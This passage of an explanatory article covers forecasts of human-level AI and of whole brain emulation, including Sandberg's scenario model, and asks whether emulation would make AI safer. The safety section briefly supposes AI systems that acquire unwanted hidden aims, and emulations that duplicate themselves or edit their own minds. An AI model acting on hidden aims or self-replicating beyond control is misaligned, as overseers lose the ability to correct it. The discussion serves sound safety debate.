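That gives about 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and under 12 years if it is 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, the arrival date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's date was later because she expected growth to slow. Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's more detailed model and got 2030.

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method worked well apart from this error. He also grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than she did, although the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought might bring it about has not appeared. But the review mainly tests how quickly computation grew. It can't yet test the biological part of the forecast, because nobody can say how much computation human-level AI takes until someone builds it, and Alexander doesn't think anyone has.

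### Which will come first?

A forecast that people still repeat gives human brain emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2064. It comes from the 2014 paper by Sandberg that also estimated energy use. His program generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the level of detail required, the project's budget, and the progress of computing, scanning and neuroscience. Each scenario needs all three technologies, so

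arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

In 20% of the model's scenarios, computers never become good enough for emulation. In the other 80%, emulation arrives before 2040 in 2.4% of cases, before 2053 in a quarter and before 2064 in half, so the overall chance of emulation before 2064 is 40%. Even this estimate assumes that neuroscientists can work out how to turn a scan into a running emulation.

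The result depends heavily on how Sandberg extrapolated past growth in computing. An earlier version with older data gave 2059, and a steady exponential curve gave 2115. He allowed between $1 million and $1 billion for the computers and set no budget for scanning, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues put the threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion. Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses" and recommends being very skeptical of the predictions.

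Other forecasts are less exact. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) considered whether emulation could arrive by 2063 and named the development of tiny probes for collecting neural data as one of the two greatest uncertainties. In 2026 the Allen Institute called a human brain simulation "likely a few decades away".

Most people expect human-level AI sooner than that. Alexander gives the main range of current forecasts as the late 2020s to the 2040s. Karpathy, who is more cautious than many in the industry, said in 2025 that agents were about a decade away from working like an employee or intern. If these forecasts are roughly right, brain emulation will probably arrive after human-level AI.

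Human-level AI could then speed up emulation by tracing neurons and fitting models. It would help less with the physical work of preparing and imaging the tissue and testing the method on mice before trying it on a human brain.

### Would emulation make AI safer?

Developers can't read a trained model's aims from its weights, and they may discover too late that training produced aims they didn't want. An emulation of a particular person would start with that person's values and habits, which other people may have known for decades. Engineers could run many copies of a trusted researcher to work on making other AI safe. Schons took up brain emulation hoping that thought and behaviour copied from human brains would keep AI closer to human values, but he is now "less certain about this assumption", given how quickly AI is developing.

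Even an accurate copy of a decent person would be a risk, because it might run much faster than a human, duplicate itself or edit its own mind, and nobody knows how a person would use such abilities. An inaccurate copy could be worse. Stress, hormones and drugs affect how living people learn and feel, so if an emulation's rules for changing its synapses were slightly wrong, it might begin as the original person and gradually become someone else. Leaving those rules out would prevent this, but the copy couldn't form lasting memories and would be of little use as a researcher. If the copy were conscious, putting it to work without its consent would also be wrong.

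A more serious objection is that researchers will probably understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. If they discover how the cortex learns so much from so little data, AI companies could build that learning rule into their own systems without including any human's values or personality. This brain-like AI would arrive before emulation and have none of its safety advantages. Research that wasn't advanced enough to help AI companies would probably also be far from producing an emulation.

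Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes this problem worse. As with the worm models, a good fit doesn't show that the fitted parts are right, so the model could become more capable and less human at the same time.

One reply is that some kinds of brain research are safer than others. A wiring map doesn't show how synapses change, so it reveals less about learning than experiments on plasticity would. Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping brains would on balance reduce the risk from AI, because maps could reveal the circuits behind human social instincts. On his view of the brain, someone would need those circuits to give an AI human-like motives.

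Another reply is that AI companies have made rapid progress without much help from neuroscience, so a partial discovery about the brain might now make little difference. This is plausible, but a better learning rule could still matter a great deal, because trained models learn from far more text than children do. Rapid progress also weakens the case for emulation as a safety measure, because an emulation can't help anyone decide how to build human-level AI if that AI comes first.

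The order in which the technologies arrive would also affect how much warning people get. In Sandberg's model, computing arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, emulations of small animals will show for years beforehand that the method works. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and there might already be enough computers to run a huge number of emulations or to run them very fast. Doing the neuroscience early would make such a surprise less likely, but neuroscience is also the research that AI companies could most easily use.
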